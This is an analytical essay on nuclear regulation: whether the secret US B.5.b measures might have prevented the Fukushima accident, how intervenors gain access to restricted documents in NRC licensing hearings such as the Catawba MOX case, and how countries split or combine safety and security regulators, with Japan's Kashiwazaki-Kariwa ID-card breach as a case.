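NAIIC concluded that the accident "may have been preventable" if NISA had passed the measures on and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had put them in place. That conclusion does not establish whether either would have done so.

NISA's record suggests it would not have acted on its own. It had told operators they did not need to consider a total blackout, because one was improbable and other precautions existed. It then asked them to write the justification for that decision. NAIIC also found that NISA and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut all power at Fukushima Daiichi.

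The agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The inquiries also found that Japan's regulators were busy with minor accidents, and that they moved staff between posts so often that they depended on the utilities for expertise (summarised in Takeda, 2013, *Lessons from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident on Nuclear Security*).

NISA could also have acted without breaking its promise to the Americans. It could have told operators to plan for a long blackout and asked them how they would open a vent without electricity. Neither step would have revealed anything about American defences against terrorists.

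But secrecy did keep others from challenging NISA's decision. The Atomic Energy Commission learned of the briefings only after the accident, from a former NRC chairman. A commission official told Asahi Shimbun that the measures could have stopped the accident from getting worse. If the commission had known in 2008, it could at least have asked NISA why it was not using them.

### Would TEPCO have adopted them in time?

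TEPCO might well have ignored the measures if NISA had told it about them without requiring them. In 2008 its engineers received an estimate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at Fukushima Daiichi, where the main site stood at 10 metres. Okuyama writes in *TEPCO and its governance*, a chapter of an independent review published ten years after the accident, that managers asked for more research instead of building defences. Masao Yoshida, who was the plant's director when the tsunami came, then headed the department responsible. In 2009 managers also rejected a proposal for a team from several departments to work on the problem.

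In its *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013), TEPCO admitted that the utilities' federation had strongly opposed making precautions against severe accidents compulsory. The utilities feared the cost and worried that new rules would help people suing to close plants. TEPCO's staff also believed that terrorism would not happen in Japan.

A direct order would probably have worked better, since TEPCO usually did what regulators asked. After the September 2001 attacks, TEPCO tightened security on NISA's instructions but added no measures of its own to limit the damage from an attack. A TEPCO official told Asahi Shimbun that the company could have acted if NISA had told it what equipment to get. This was a convenient claim to make after the accident, but it fits the company's earlier behaviour.

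Even if NISA had acted on the briefings, TEPCO might not have been ready by March 2011. The government asked for an earlier set of accident precautions in 1992, and TEPCO took until 2002 to finish them. At that speed, it would have finished work requested in 2006 in 2016. Batteries, hoses and air bottles are much quicker to buy than permanent equipment is to install, so TEPCO could have had them in time if NISA had acted soon after the first briefing. If NISA had waited until the second, TEPCO would have had less than three years to buy the equipment, write the instructions and train the staff.

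### What TEPCO could have found out for itself

In December 2012, TEPCO listed public documents that could have alerted it to the measures despite the secrecy. The list, in slides titled *How Did We Come to Know about B.5.b?* and subtitled "It Passed by Our Unobservant Eyes Many Times", included a 2006 report for the US Congress that recommended sprays to cool spent fuel in a badly damaged building, and an April 2008 Federal Register notice about the planned rule on losing large areas of a plant.

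TEPCO could have learned from those documents that American plants were preparing for something, but not necessarily how. The rule the NRC adopted in March 2009 named three subjects: firefighting, limiting damage to the fuel and reducing the release of radioactive material. An engineer could not learn from it how to power a relief valve from a battery or where to keep the air bottles.

Someone at TEPCO did ask at least once. In 2009, after an enquiry from the NRC about aircraft crashes, the manager in charge of reactor safety took questions to NISA, which had by then attended both briefings. TEPCO says it received no information.

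### Would they have worked after the tsunami?

TEPCO's staff improvised several of the same steps during the accident. They pumped in water from fire engines and used temporary batteries to restore power to water gauges and valves. TEPCO concluded that adopting the American measures beforehand might have slowed the accident and eased it "somewhat".

But NEI had planned for a crash or an explosion, not an earthquake and a flood. It did not require the equipment to withstand earthquakes or ask for spares, and it assumed that staff could enter the reactor building for most of the steps at a boiling water reactor. Storing a pump 100 yards away protects it from a fire in the building, but a tsunami could still reach it. At Fukushima, the tsunami flooded the whole area around the reactor buildings, swept away vehicles and left debris and open manholes in the way. A plant could also meet the guideline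 with one portable pump for several tasks, but at Fukushima three reactors were in trouble at once.

After the accident, the NRC tightened its requirements on one of these points, telling American plants to put the parts for opening vents by hand where staff could easily reach them and to consider how hot those places might become.

Reactor 1 would have been the hardest to save because its core was damaged so soon. NAIIC also suspected that the earthquake had caused a small leak there, which could have left even less time. Cooling systems at the other two reactors ran for longer. By TEPCO's analysis, core damage began at reactor 3 about 43 hours after the tsunami and at reactor 2 about 76 hours after it. Staff who had practised using a tested pump would have had a much better chance at those two reactors, even if they had needed a day to clear a path.

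Training might have mattered as much as equipment. The government's Investigation Committee compared Fukushima Daiichi with its sister plant, Fukushima Daini, which the tsunami also hit. At Daiichi's reactor 3, staff shut down a cooling pump before they had another source of water ready, and the flow stopped for more than six hours. Staff at Daini first checked that the replacement worked, although they also had outside power and less to cope with. The committee's *Wrap-up and Recommendations* said it was difficult to tell whether lowering the pressure and adding water sooner at reactors 1 and 3 would have prevented the explosions.

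The measures could therefore have made a large difference at reactors 2 and 3, but only if NISA had required them and TEPCO had prepared in time. Suppose there was a two in three chance that NISA would require them, the same chance that TEPCO would then prepare in time, and the same chance that the measures would then make a large difference. The chance of all three would be about 30%. These odds are invented, and NISA's record suggests that the first is too high. NAIIC was right to say only that the accident *may* have been preventable.

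### How a security label can hide a safety measure

The engineers who could have used the B.5.b measures for safety never heard about them, because the NRC had classed them as protection against terrorists. The label also affected how useful the measures seemed to people who did hear about them. Taguchi judged them by the chance that someone would fly an aircraft into a Japanese plant. The chance that a plant would lose all its power for *any* reason was a better test, and in Japan much of that risk came from earthquakes and tsunamis.

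American regulators had a similar difficulty, even though the NRC handles both safety and security and every American plant had the counter-terrorism measures. Until after Fukushima, the NRC's safety rule on blackouts relied on power returning within hours. INPO (2012), the American industry's safety body, concluded that both TEPCO and "the broader commercial nuclear industry" had been unprepared for such extreme conditions.

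The NRC had a reason for secrecy, since attackers who know where a plant keeps its emergency pump can destroy the pump too. But staff at another plant need to know how to open a valve when the power is off, and they can learn that without being told where the pump is or which buildings are most vulnerable. In August 2011 the NRC published some of the guideline without the rest, and it could have given NISA a similar version to pass on in 2006.

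Japan has since combined the two purposes in its safety standards. According to FoE Japan (2026), an environmental group, plants must have backup facilities that can prevent damage to the containment after a deliberate aircraft crash or other terrorist attack. Japan's new regulator still discusses the specifics of terrorism in private, according to its minutes (Nuclear Regulation Authority, 2021), but the utilities now know what they have to build.

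## Restricted information in nuclear licensing hearings

NISA could set the American measures aside partly because hardly anyone outside the agency knew about them. In the United States, people who live near a reactor can challenge its licence at a hearing, and the NRC sometimes lets their lawyers and experts read restricted documents to do so. A campaign group brought such a challenge between 2003 and 2005, when Duke Energy wanted to test plutonium fuel at its Catawba plant in South Carolina. The group obtained a closed hearing on the plant's security, but it spent much of the case arguing about which documents it could read.

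### How an outsider challenges a licence

When a company applies to build a reactor or change its licence, the NRC publishes a notice inviting requests for a hearing. Under eCFR's *Rules of General Applicability*, as of July 2026, anyone whose interests the decision may affect usually has 60 days to request one. That person or group must show standing (a personal stake in the outcome) and propose at least one acceptable contention (a specific challenge to the application). Those who do both join the case as intervenors.

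Standing is often easier to establish than an admissible contention. For construction permits, the NRC presumes that anyone living within about 50 miles of a proposed power reactor has standing, according to the NRC's *Memorandum and Order (Ruling on Intervention Petition)* (2026), a decision about a project in Texas. For a contention, the group must cite facts or expert opinion, identify the parts of the application it disputes and give its reasons. An unsupported complaint that a plant has too few guards would fail, but a group might succeed by showing that the application assumes the police will arrive in 10 minutes when county records give an average of 25.

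Three parts of the NRC take part in these cases:

- The staff review the application and usually argue their own position at the hearing.
- A licensing board, which had three judges in each case below, chooses which contentions to hear and rules on them.
- The Commission, the panel of up to five people who head the agency, hears appeals and can overrule the board.

An intervenor may therefore have to argue against both the company and the NRC's staff.

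Outsiders cannot identify mistakes in documents they are not allowed to read. The NRC therefore lets them apply for access to restricted documents before they file their contentions.

### What SGI and SUNSI cover

The Atomic Energy Act protects Safeguards Information (SGI) from publication. SGI can include security measures and the location of equipment vital to a plant's safety. A drawing that shows where a plant keeps its emergency pumps can therefore be SGI, even if the person requesting it is concerned about flooding.

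Sensitive unclassified non-safeguards information (SUNSI) can cover much of a safety argument, because it includes trade secrets. When the company that runs a uranium enrichment plant in New Mexico applied to change its licence in 2024, it sent six enclosures and asked the NRC to withhold three. One described the proposed changes, and the other two came from a summary of the plant's safety analysis. *Louisiana Energy Services, LLC, dba Urenco USA; National Enrichment Facility* (2025), the NRC's hearing notice, lists them. A group with no interest in physical security might still need restricted documents to challenge such an application.

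### Trustworthiness and need to know

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies two separate tests before it shows anyone Safeguards Information (SGI). The person must be trustworthy, which the NRC judges from fingerprints, criminal records and a background check. They must also have a "need to know", meaning that they need that particular information to do a task. In a hearing, the task is to prepare or argue a contention.

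People can pass the trustworthiness test but fail the need-to-know test, or the reverse. A retired general with a high clearance may be trustworthy but have no need to know where Catawba's guards stand. An engineer whose contention depends on the guards' positions may need to know them, but would fail the trustworthiness test if a background check found a conviction for selling confidential documents.

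The NRC staff decide whether a requester needs to know the information, and the agency's Office of Administration decides whether that person is trustworthy. Requesters must explain why they need the information for a specific contention and show that they, or an expert working for them, have the technical skill to use it. The NRC warns that broad requests will probably fail and that its staff may black out parts of a document before releasing it.

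SUNSI is easier to obtain because the NRC does not require a background check. People who request it must explain why the public version of a document is not enough, and they may have to sign a promise not to disclose what they read.

### The steps and deadlines

The notice for the enrichment plant included the NRC's timetable for requests. The days in the table run from publication of the notice.

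| Day | SUNSI | SGI |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Last day to request access | Last day to request access, with fingerprints, a background form and $369 per person |
| 20 | Staff decide whether the group probably has standing and needs the information | Staff decide whether the group probably has standing and needs to know |
| 25 | Last day to challenge a refusal, or for the company to object to a release | Last day to challenge a refusal |
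| 40 | Staff finish preparing the documents and propose terms of access | |
| 60 | Contentions based on public information are due | Contentions based on public information are due |
| 190 | | Staff finish the background checks and propose terms of access |

Once a judge approves the terms, the group should get access within three days. It then has at least 25 days to file contentions based on what it has read. For SGI, the NRC may first inspect where the group will keep the documents, or the group can read them at an approved site.

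The ten-day limit is hard for a small local group to meet. In that time its members have to notice the announcement, find an expert and explain why they need a document they have never seen. The NRC accepts later requests only if the group had a good reason for the delay.

The SGI timetable is also slow. Even if a judge approved the terms as soon as the staff proposed them on day 190, the two sides would exchange written arguments until about day 250. The board would not decide whether to hear the contention until after that.

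That may clash with a rule the NRC issued in November 2026. The NRC aims to finish most contested cases in about a year and the simplest in about six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Hearings will start soon after the board accepts a contention, rather than after the staff finish their technical review. Morgan Lewis' *Up & Atom* expects the shorter deadlines to require more work early in a case.

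The NRC's announcement does not mention access to restricted documents. If background checks still take up to 180 days, a contention based on Safeguards Information (SGI) could not fit into a six-month case. The NRC would have to put such cases on a slower track or start the checks sooner.

### Why four fuel assemblies needed extra security

In February 2003, Duke applied to load four assemblies of mixed oxide (MOX) fuel, which contains both uranium and plutonium, into one of Catawba's reactors. The other 189 assemblies in the core would contain ordinary fuel. The test was part of an American and Russian programme to dispose of surplus plutonium from nuclear weapons by using it in power stations. If the test went well, Duke could later apply to use MOX fuel in larger quantities.

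Someone who stole enough plutonium might be able to make a bomb, so the NRC has much stricter security rules for sites that hold a "formula quantity". The threshold is 5,000 grams, but each gram of plutonium counts as 2.5, so 2,000 grams is enough to reach it. Reactors that hold plutonium only in spent fuel are exempt from the stricter rules, because spent fuel is highly radioactive and the plutonium is hard to separate. Catawba would come under these rules from when the fresh MOX fuel arrived until staff loaded it into the reactor.

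Only two other sites in the country were subject to those rules, and both were fuel-processing factories. Duke planned some extra security for the MOX fuel but asked the NRC for exemptions from several requirements it considered unnecessary at a reactor. These requirements covered workers' clearances, access and searches, physical barriers, and an armed response team.

Duke argued that its fuel was much harder to steal and use than the material at the factories. Each assembly was more than 12 feet long and weighed about 1,500 pounds. Less than 6% of the fuel was plutonium, and thieves would need a large amount of fuel and an elaborate process to extract enough plutonium for a weapon. The Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League (BREDL), a campaign group that opposed the application, replied that the regulations made no distinction between a reactor and a factory holding the same quantity.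 It also argued that Duke could not defend the fuel without the measures it wanted to skip.

### The fight over the missing baseline

BREDL's lawyer, Diane Curran, and its expert witness, Edwin Lyman, both held clearances above the level required for SGI. In December 2003, at Duke's request, the board set terms under which they could read the company's security plan for the MOX fuel. Curran then also asked the NRC for the confidential orders that had tightened security at Catawba earlier that year, and for classified details of the design basis threat, the attack that a site must be able to defeat.

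BREDL considered these documents the "law" against which it had to judge Duke's plan. It said that without them, its contentions would rest on a "sheer guess" about the standard. The staff answered that they would judge the plan only against published regulations, not against the orders.

In January 2004, two of the three judges ordered the staff to hand over the SGI but not the classified documents. The third judge had missed the oral argument. A few days later the board told the staff to admit Curran and Lyman to a closed meeting with Duke, and the staff cancelled the meeting.

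The NRC (2004) reversed both orders on 18 February. The commissioners did not doubt that Curran and Lyman were trustworthy, but ruled that they did not need to know the information. To meet that test, information must be "indispensable", not just relevant or useful as context. The case concerned only the extra security for the MOX fuel, and BREDL had already seen Duke's plan for that. The group could assume that Catawba would meet all its other security requirements. The commissioners also held that a licensing board has no power over the staff's own meetings.

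The commissioners had a good argument about the scope of the case. If the official reviewers did not need the orders to judge Duke's plan, it is harder to see why BREDL did. But it is also difficult to judge an addition without knowing what it adds to. If Duke had proposed three more guards, for example, whether three were enough would depend partly on how many attackers the plant had to be ready for, and the published rule does not give that number.

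The commissioners also told boards to give "considerable deference" to the staff when deciding who needs to know. Staff who handle security documents every day are well placed to judge what a document would reveal. But in this case they were also arguing against BREDL, so one side had a lot of influence over what evidence the other could use. The board could still overrule the staff, but the commissioners had just shown that they might reverse the board.

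### Arguing about documents that neither side had read

BREDL filed five security contentions in March 2004. The board accepted one, rejected three and referred the fifth to the Commission. In the referred contention, BREDL argued that the NRC had set a tougher design basis threat for the two fuel factories after the attacks of September 2001, and that Duke had ignored it.

In the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2004) of 7 July, the commissioners refused to let BREDL pursue the point. They said the tougher threat standard came from orders that applied only to the two factories to which they were addressed. BREDL and Duke had both argued about the importance of these orders without having seen them.

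The surviving contention was that Duke had failed to justify its exemptions. To prepare for the hearing, BREDL asked for two classified guidance documents written for the factories. The board agreed, but in October the Commission reversed it again. The commissioners wrote that there was "no rational reason" for security at Catawba to differ significantly from what the site already had.

BREDL complained that this settled the case before the hearing had taken place. In December the commissioners rejected the complaint in the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2004), which ended the dispute. They said that deciding who needs a document sometimes means considering matters that "arguably touch on the merits". They had left the board to decide whether Duke's measures were adequate, and they promised to review its decision with an open mind.

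The complaint had some merit. To decide whether guidance for the factories was useful, the commissioners had to consider how closely Catawba resembled a factory, and Duke's case for its exemptions depended largely on the same comparison. Some overlap is hard to avoid, because judging whether a document is necessary requires some view of what the case is about. But the NRC could have given the ruling on access to someone who would not later decide the case.

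These disputes took up much of the board's time. In the NRC's *Final Partial Initial Decision* (2005), the judges cited as examples 20 of their own rulings on sensitive information and six from the Commission. The judges did not always side with BREDL. In September 2004, they agreed with the staff that the group did not need to see a revision of the security plan.

### The closed hearing and the sealed decision

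The board heard the security evidence in closed session from 11 to 14 January 2005. Duke submitted written testimony from five witnesses and the staff from six. Lyman was BREDL's only witness. The transcript is about 1,500 pages long, and all of it is SGI.

The staff approved the licence change and the exemptions on 3 March, before the board had ruled. BREDL called the timing unlawful and asked the Commission on 9 March to intervene. The staff had found that the change posed no significant hazards, and NRC rules did not allow BREDL to appeal against that finding. The board ruled on 10 March, which made the request moot.

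The judges found that Duke had justified its exemptions, provided it met four conditions. They sealed the decision because it described Catawba's security measures in detail, but published a short notice of the outcome. After consulting the parties and an adviser the Commission had appointed to help them with security classification, they released a redacted version on 18 April.

None of the parties appealed, but the commissioners decided to review the conditions anyway. Duke and the staff argued that all four were unnecessary. BREDL defended them as a way to make Duke's promises enforceable, which suggests that some may have covered things Duke had already said it would do.

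In June the commissioners rejected all four. The NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2005) said that the board had overestimated how attractive the fuel would be to terrorists and had given too little weight to the evidence from Duke and the staff. The commissioners concluded that Catawba's guards and security measures could defeat either of the two attack scenarios BREDL had devised. They also criticised the board's judges for interpreting the design basis threat themselves, and told boards to refer such questions to the Commission.

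Because the order was public, it does not discuss the conditions in detail, and readers cannot tell what the commissioners found wrong with each one. The evidence the order cites on the fuel's attractiveness is also Safeguards Information (SGI). Three judges and the commissioners examined the same record and disagreed about whether Duke needed to do more, and the public has no good way to decide who was right.

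Duke had already complied with all four conditions by then. The commissioners said they ruled anyway to avoid appearing to approve of the conditions.

### What the cleared outsiders contributed

Duke and the NRC staff agreed on the exemptions, so without BREDL there would probably have been no hearing on them. BREDL's scenarios gave Duke and the staff specific attacks to answer, and the judges had to consider whether the guards would defeat them. This test was useful even if Duke passed it, because BREDL wanted the plan to fail and had looked for its weaknesses.

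It is less clear whether BREDL made the plant more secure. Duke carried out the four conditions, and if the judges were right that they were needed, Catawba was better protected while the fresh fuel was on site. The commissioners thought the conditions were unnecessary. BREDL did not change the NRC's standards, and the commissioners gave boards less freedom to interpret the design basis threat.

In February 2004, the commissioners gave three main reasons for limiting access. First, nobody can undo a disclosure ("a bell cannot be unrung"). Second, the staff had warned that the documents covered much of the NRC's security work since September 2001 and were relevant to every operating plant, so a leak could do harm far beyond Catawba. Third, the chance of an accidental leak rises in proportion to the number of people who hold the information, even if they all have clearances.

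The last reason is weaker than it sounds when only a few people want access. As an invented example, suppose 2,000 people at plants and agencies already hold the orders, and each reader is equally likely to leak them by accident. Letting Curran and Lyman read them would raise the risk by 0.1%. If 50 other groups each sent two people, the risk would rise by about another 5%. A small law office may be more likely to make a mistake than a power plant, but the NRC can reduce that danger by having people read the documents in a secure room and leave their notes there.

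Sharing information that is useless to the person who wants it can be too risky even if it adds only a little risk. The commissioners' best argument was therefore that the orders were outside the scope of the case, and they did not need the "indispensable" test to make it. That test also excludes information that is not essential but would help a cleared expert find a real weakness. This is a serious loss for a reviewer whose job is to find what others have missed, because it is hard to prove that a document is indispensable before reading it.

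The commissioners suggested a compromise: when a board finds a need to know, the staff can release part of a document, or a version with the most sensitive details removed. At Catawba, the staff might have told Lyman whether the 2003 orders changed anything that affected the MOX fuel without handing over the orders, though he would have had to trust their summary.

### The closed hearing that the NRC refused

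Curran also represented San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace in its dispute with the NRC over the spent fuel store at Diablo Canyon. After the court ruled in 2006 that the NRC could not refuse outright to consider attacks, the staff wrote a new environmental study. They estimated that even in the most severe plausible attack, the nearest resident would probably receive a radiation dose well below 5 rem, the yearly limit for American nuclear workers. The NRC concluded that it did not need a full environmental impact statement.

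The staff kept secret the details of the attacks and the amount of radioactive material they assumed would escape. Mothers for Peace suspected that the staff had left out an important case, in which an attacker sets fire to the fuel and its zirconium casing and spreads contamination over a wide area. The estimated doses seemed too small to include such a fire. The group asked to see the underlying studies and argue the point in a closed hearing.

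The NRC refused to let the group's representatives read the withheld documents, even under an order forbidding them to disclose what they learned. The commissioners said that any benefit of access would be smaller than the security risk. The NRC did give the group a list of the documents, with the legal reason for withholding each one, and allowed it to dispute those reasons.

The Ninth Circuit upheld the refusal in February 2011. Thomas (2011) wrote in *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC* that neither the National Environmental Policy Act nor the Atomic Energy Act requires a closed hearing, so the NRC was free to decide whether to hold one. He accepted that the NRC might have procedures for such a hearing and that the group's lawyer and expert might have the right clearances, but concluded that neither fact gave the group a right to one. The judges assumed that the NRC's legal grounds for withholding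 the documents were valid because the group had not disputed them.

The NRC still had to consider any information the group sent in. Thomas found that it had done so, because the staff knew about the fire scenario and had assured the commissioners that it did not change their conclusion. He was sceptical of the NRC's claim that hearing arguments about alternative attacks would be impractical, but thought the need for secrecy was reason enough to refuse to hear them.

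The ruling is a reasonable reading of the two laws, since neither describes how a hearing on secret evidence should work, but it leaves outsiders in a weak position. Mothers for Peace could describe the fire to the staff but could not find out what the staff had assumed about it or whether those assumptions were mistaken. The commissioners said they would check the staff's analysis, so the NRC was checking its own work. At Catawba, by contrast, Lyman could read Duke's plan and tell independent-minded judges what he thought was wrong with it. After 2011, a group in the Ninth Circuit could not count on the same opportunity when it challenged an environmental study.

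### A contention built on SUNSI in Texas

In March 2025, Long Mott Energy applied for a permit to build four gas-cooled reactors in Calhoun County, Texas. A local group, San Antonio Bay Estuarine Waterkeeper, wanted to challenge the safety of the design, and part of the application was sensitive unclassified non-safeguards information (SUNSI).

The NRC published its notice on 10 June, and the group requested access on 20 June, the last day allowed. The staff agreed on 30 June that the group had an adequate reason, and the company did not object. A judge approved the terms on 22 July, and the company provided the information a week later, seven weeks after the notice. On 25 August the group filed a safety contention based on what it had read.

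Access was much quicker than at Catawba, mainly because nobody opposed it. The case does not show how the NRC would handle a disputed request, or one for SGI, which would have required background checks.

On 22 January 2026 the NRC board ruled that the group's contention did not meet the NRC's requirements. It gave its reasons in a separate decision, which it withheld from the public while the participants proposed redactions. In its public ruling the same day, the board granted the group a hearing on part of a different contention, about whether the company had shown that it could pay for the reactors.

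## One regulator or two: how countries arrange nuclear safety and security

Of the seven countries compared below, six give nuclear safety and nuclear security to the same regulator and one, France, keeps them apart. Supporters of a single regulator expect it to notice conflicts between the two sooner and settle them faster. But officials in the same body can still fail to share what they know. In January 2021 the heads of Japan's nuclear regulator learned that their staff had known for four months about a security breach at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant.

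### Three arrangements

A government can organise the work in three main ways:

- One body regulates both safety and security.
- Two bodies regulate them separately, with a duty to coordinate. The IAEA's safety advisers consider a formal way of consulting each other essential here, so that the two sets of requirements are compatible.
- One body regulates both but depends on intelligence agencies for knowledge of the threat, and on the police or armed forces to help fight off an attack.

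In practice, a single regulator nearly always needs this outside help, as the NRC does when it sets the design basis threat.

Merging the safety and security regulators brings together only part of a country's nuclear security. According to the IAEA's *The Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security Interface* (2021), some participants at a 2018 meeting in Vienna wanted to call the regulator's work "regulatory nuclear security" and to use "national nuclear security" for a wider category that also includes the security forces, the intelligence agencies and the ministries of defence and foreign affairs.

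| Country | Safety regulator | Security regulator | How the arrangement came about |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Same | Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission; the NRC opened in 1975 |
| Canada | Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission | Same | A new nuclear law took effect in 2000 |
| United Kingdom | Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) | Same | The civil nuclear security office joined the safety inspectors in 2007; they became ONR in 2011 |
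| Sweden | Swedish Radiation Safety Authority | Same | The nuclear and radiation protection regulators merged in 2008 |
| South Korea | Nuclear Safety and Security Commission | Same | The government set up a separate regulator in 2011, after Fukushima |
| Japan | Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) | Same | The NRA replaced NISA in 2012, after Fukushima |
| France | Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection Authority (ASNR) | The ministry responsible for energy | ASNR took over safety in 2025; security stayed with the ministry |

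### Why countries changed

Few of these countries set out to combine safety and security regulation. The US Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Japan set up the NRA in 2012 for a similar reason. According to a March 2021 briefing by the NRA's secretariat, the government wanted to separate regulation from promotion after the Fukushima accident and bring regulation together in one independent body. South Korea also took regulation away from a ministry that promoted nuclear research. The number of countries with one regulator is weak evidence that merging safety and security works well, since most were trying to solve a different problem.

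Britain came closest to a deliberate merger. Its civil nuclear security office had been part of the Department of Trade and Industry, which also handled energy policy. In 2007, when the government was trying to reduce the number of separate inspectorates, it moved the office to the Health and Safety Executive, where the nuclear safety inspectors already worked. Parliament made the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) an independent public body in 2014.

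Britain may consolidate its nuclear regulation further. In November 2025 a government taskforce recommended that a single commission take the final decision when several regulators are involved in a nuclear project, and that ONR absorb the defence nuclear safety regulator.

France carried out a different merger in January 2025, combining its safety regulator with the Institute for Radiation Protection and Nuclear Safety (IRSN), the public body that gave the regulator technical advice. The government wanted faster reviews as it prepared to build new reactors. Critics feared that experts would lose the freedom to disagree with the officials making the decisions. Security at civil plants stayed with a senior defence and security official in the ministry.

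In advice to the NRA, Philippe Jamet, a former French safety regulator, wrote that France regulated safety and security separately but that both regulators used IRSN's experts. Even so, he had spent about 15 years at IRSN without ever being deeply involved in security. Fuketa, Tanaka and colleagues (2022) published his advice with their replies in *NRA comments on advisors' advice/comments received for two issues*.

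Toyoshi Fuketa, then the NRA's chairman, replied that Japan had the opposite arrangement. The NRA regulated both safety and security, but the state research agency that advised it on safety had no official role in advising it on security. South Korea's single regulator likewise uses one technical institute for safety and another for security and nuclear safeguards. A country can therefore have a single regulator but keep its technical experts separate, or do the reverse.

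### The case for one regulator

The argument for merging has four steps:

1. Safety and security measures affect each other at the same plant.
2. Staff who work for one body will notice a conflict sooner than staff of two bodies.
3. One set of leaders can then settle it with one decision.
4. The plant receives one consistent set of requirements and has less work to do.

The locked doors and closed corridors described earlier support the first step. The second depends on whether the staff talk to each other. A Japanese case shows how this can work. Kansai Electric wanted to install digital reactor shutdown panels outside the main control room at its Mihama plant. Such panels are safety equipment, but hackers might be able to attack them. According to the NRA's *FY 2020 Annual Report*, the commissioners discussed in August 2020 what the reviewers of the plant's security plan should look for.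 The company then submitted an assessment of its defences against cyberattack, and the commissioners considered the results in January and February 2021 before the NRA approved the change.

Two separate regulators could have reviewed the same panels, but they would first have had to agree on which of them would ask about hacking. If they disagreed about the answer, a higher authority might have had to decide. The 2001 US law gave the Secretary of Transportation that role in disputes between the FAA and the TSA. A single regulator can settle such disputes internally, which is the strongest argument for merging.

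Plants can also benefit from having a single regulator, but not automatically. Participants at the Vienna meeting warned that operators can become confused if a country writes detailed rules for security but sets only general goals for safety, or the other way round. A single regulator can make that mistake as easily as two can. Some countries avoid it by having safety and security staff write regulations together, use the same licensing process and follow a joint inspection plan. Two regulators could do much of this by agreement, though it would take more effort.

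### The case for two regulators

Supporters of separation fear that a merged regulator will neglect security. Its leaders usually come from safety and spend most of their time on it, so they may not notice when the security work is weak. The head of a separate security regulator works only on security. Fuketa gave this view some support at a press conference on 10 February 2021, where he admitted that he and his colleagues mostly dealt with safety cases and that a serious security finding had surprised him.

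Another worry is that if safety and security staff share files and meetings, officials may restrict safety documents as well as security ones, because that is easier than working out which pages are sensitive. In Fuketa's experience, departments that could not decide where to draw the line tended to withhold too much, and power companies had blacked out more of their documents than they needed to because it was less trouble. But some of his examples came from reviews of safety equipment and commercial secrets, so separating the regulators would not solve the problem. A separate security regulator might even be more secretive, since nobody in it would have a duty to inform the public about safety.

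Separation might also provide a second opinion, but only if both regulators examine the same things, which regulators with separate remits rarely do. Suppose that each regulator misses one dangerous flaw in five. If both independently examined every flaw, they would together miss only one in 25. In practice, the safety regulator checks that a pump starts, and the security regulator checks that intruders cannot reach it. Each flaw then gets only one review, so the regulators still miss one in five, and a flaw that falls between their remits may get no review. A country that wants a second opinion has to pay two teams to do some of the same work. Both teams can belong to one regulator, although they may be less willing to contradict each other if they have the same boss.

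The best argument for separation is that an outside body can object openly. A security official who thinks the safety department is wrong may have to accept the chairman's decision, whereas a separate agency can refuse its consent or take the dispute to a minister. This helps only if the agency knows about the problem and has the power to act. The FAA could object to the Army's laser near El Paso, but it had to close the airspace to make its objection effective.

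### What the IAEA's evidence can show

The IAEA's safety advisers wrote in 2010 that "many countries see advantages" in a single regulator because safety and security are so closely related. They did not say which countries or how many. They were reporting what governments think, and gave no figures on how well the arrangement had worked.

The Vienna meeting brought together over 120 people from 64 countries. Some participants from countries with a single regulator praised what they called "one organization — one culture", which they said let officials consider both safety and security in every decision and avoid conflicting rules. Others pointed out that staff can work in isolation within one regulator as well as between several. Participants from countries with separate regulators described cooperation agreements and regular meetings. The IAEA stresses that its account of the meeting is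 not a consensus, and that some countries intended to keep their existing arrangements.

No published study appears to compare the results of having one regulator with those of having two. Such a study would be hard to do because serious accidents and attacks are rare, countries differ in their reactors, their wealth and the threats they face, and much of the record on security is secret. Counting known failures could give the wrong answer, because a regulator that looks hard for problems and publishes them would seem to do worse than one that hides them.

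Even a single regulator can fail to share ideas internally. Before Fukushima, the NRC did not apply the thinking behind its secret security measures to its safety rule on blackouts. We can see how this happens in more detail at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, because the NRA published who knew what and when.

### The borrowed ID card

Kashiwazaki-Kariwa belongs to TEPCO, the owner of Fukushima Daiichi. On 20 September 2020, a control room employee could not find his ID card in his locker. He should have reported the loss so that the security staff could cancel the card. Instead he took a card from the unlocked locker of a colleague who was off that day.

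A contract guard at the outer gate compared the man's face with the card several times and had doubts, but let him through. At the inner gate the system rejected him repeatedly and alerted a TEPCO security employee, who also noticed that he did not match the stored photograph. This employee had no authority to change anyone's access, but told a contract guard to store the man's identifying data on the borrowed card. Another guard recognised the man and spoke to him, but he gave his colleague's name and went on to the control room.

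That evening he found his own card at the back of his locker. The next morning his colleague's card did not work, because it now held someone else's data. The security employee who had authorised the change became suspicious, questioned the colleague and found out what had happened. TEPCO told the NRA's security division the same day.

The man was allowed to be in the control room, so the immediate harm was small. Fuketa was more troubled by the guards. He said a plant has to assume that someone will eventually try to use another person's card, just as safety engineers assume that equipment will fail. At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the system correctly raised an alarm, but staff then changed the data to stop it. The plant had no rule about who could change the data.

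### Four months inside the regulator

The NRA has five commissioners, including the chairman, and a secretariat that does the daily work. In September 2020 the commissioners were about to finish a long review of TEPCO's operational safety programme for Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. The programme included promises TEPCO made in 2017, when the NRA examined whether the company responsible for Fukushima was fit to run another nuclear plant. The timeline below comes from the secretariat's briefing and Fuketa's answers to reporters.

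| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 September 2020 | TEPCO tells the NRA's security division about the card |
| 23 September | The commissioners agree to the safety programme in the morning; the secretariat's deputy head hears about the card, apparently after the meeting |
| Early October | The head of the secretariat hears about it |
| 30 October | The NRA formally approves the safety programme |
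| December | The commissioners meet TEPCO's president, who knows about the card and does not mention it |
| 19 January 2021 | The secretariat tells Fuketa |
| 26 January | The secretariat tells the commissioners as a body |

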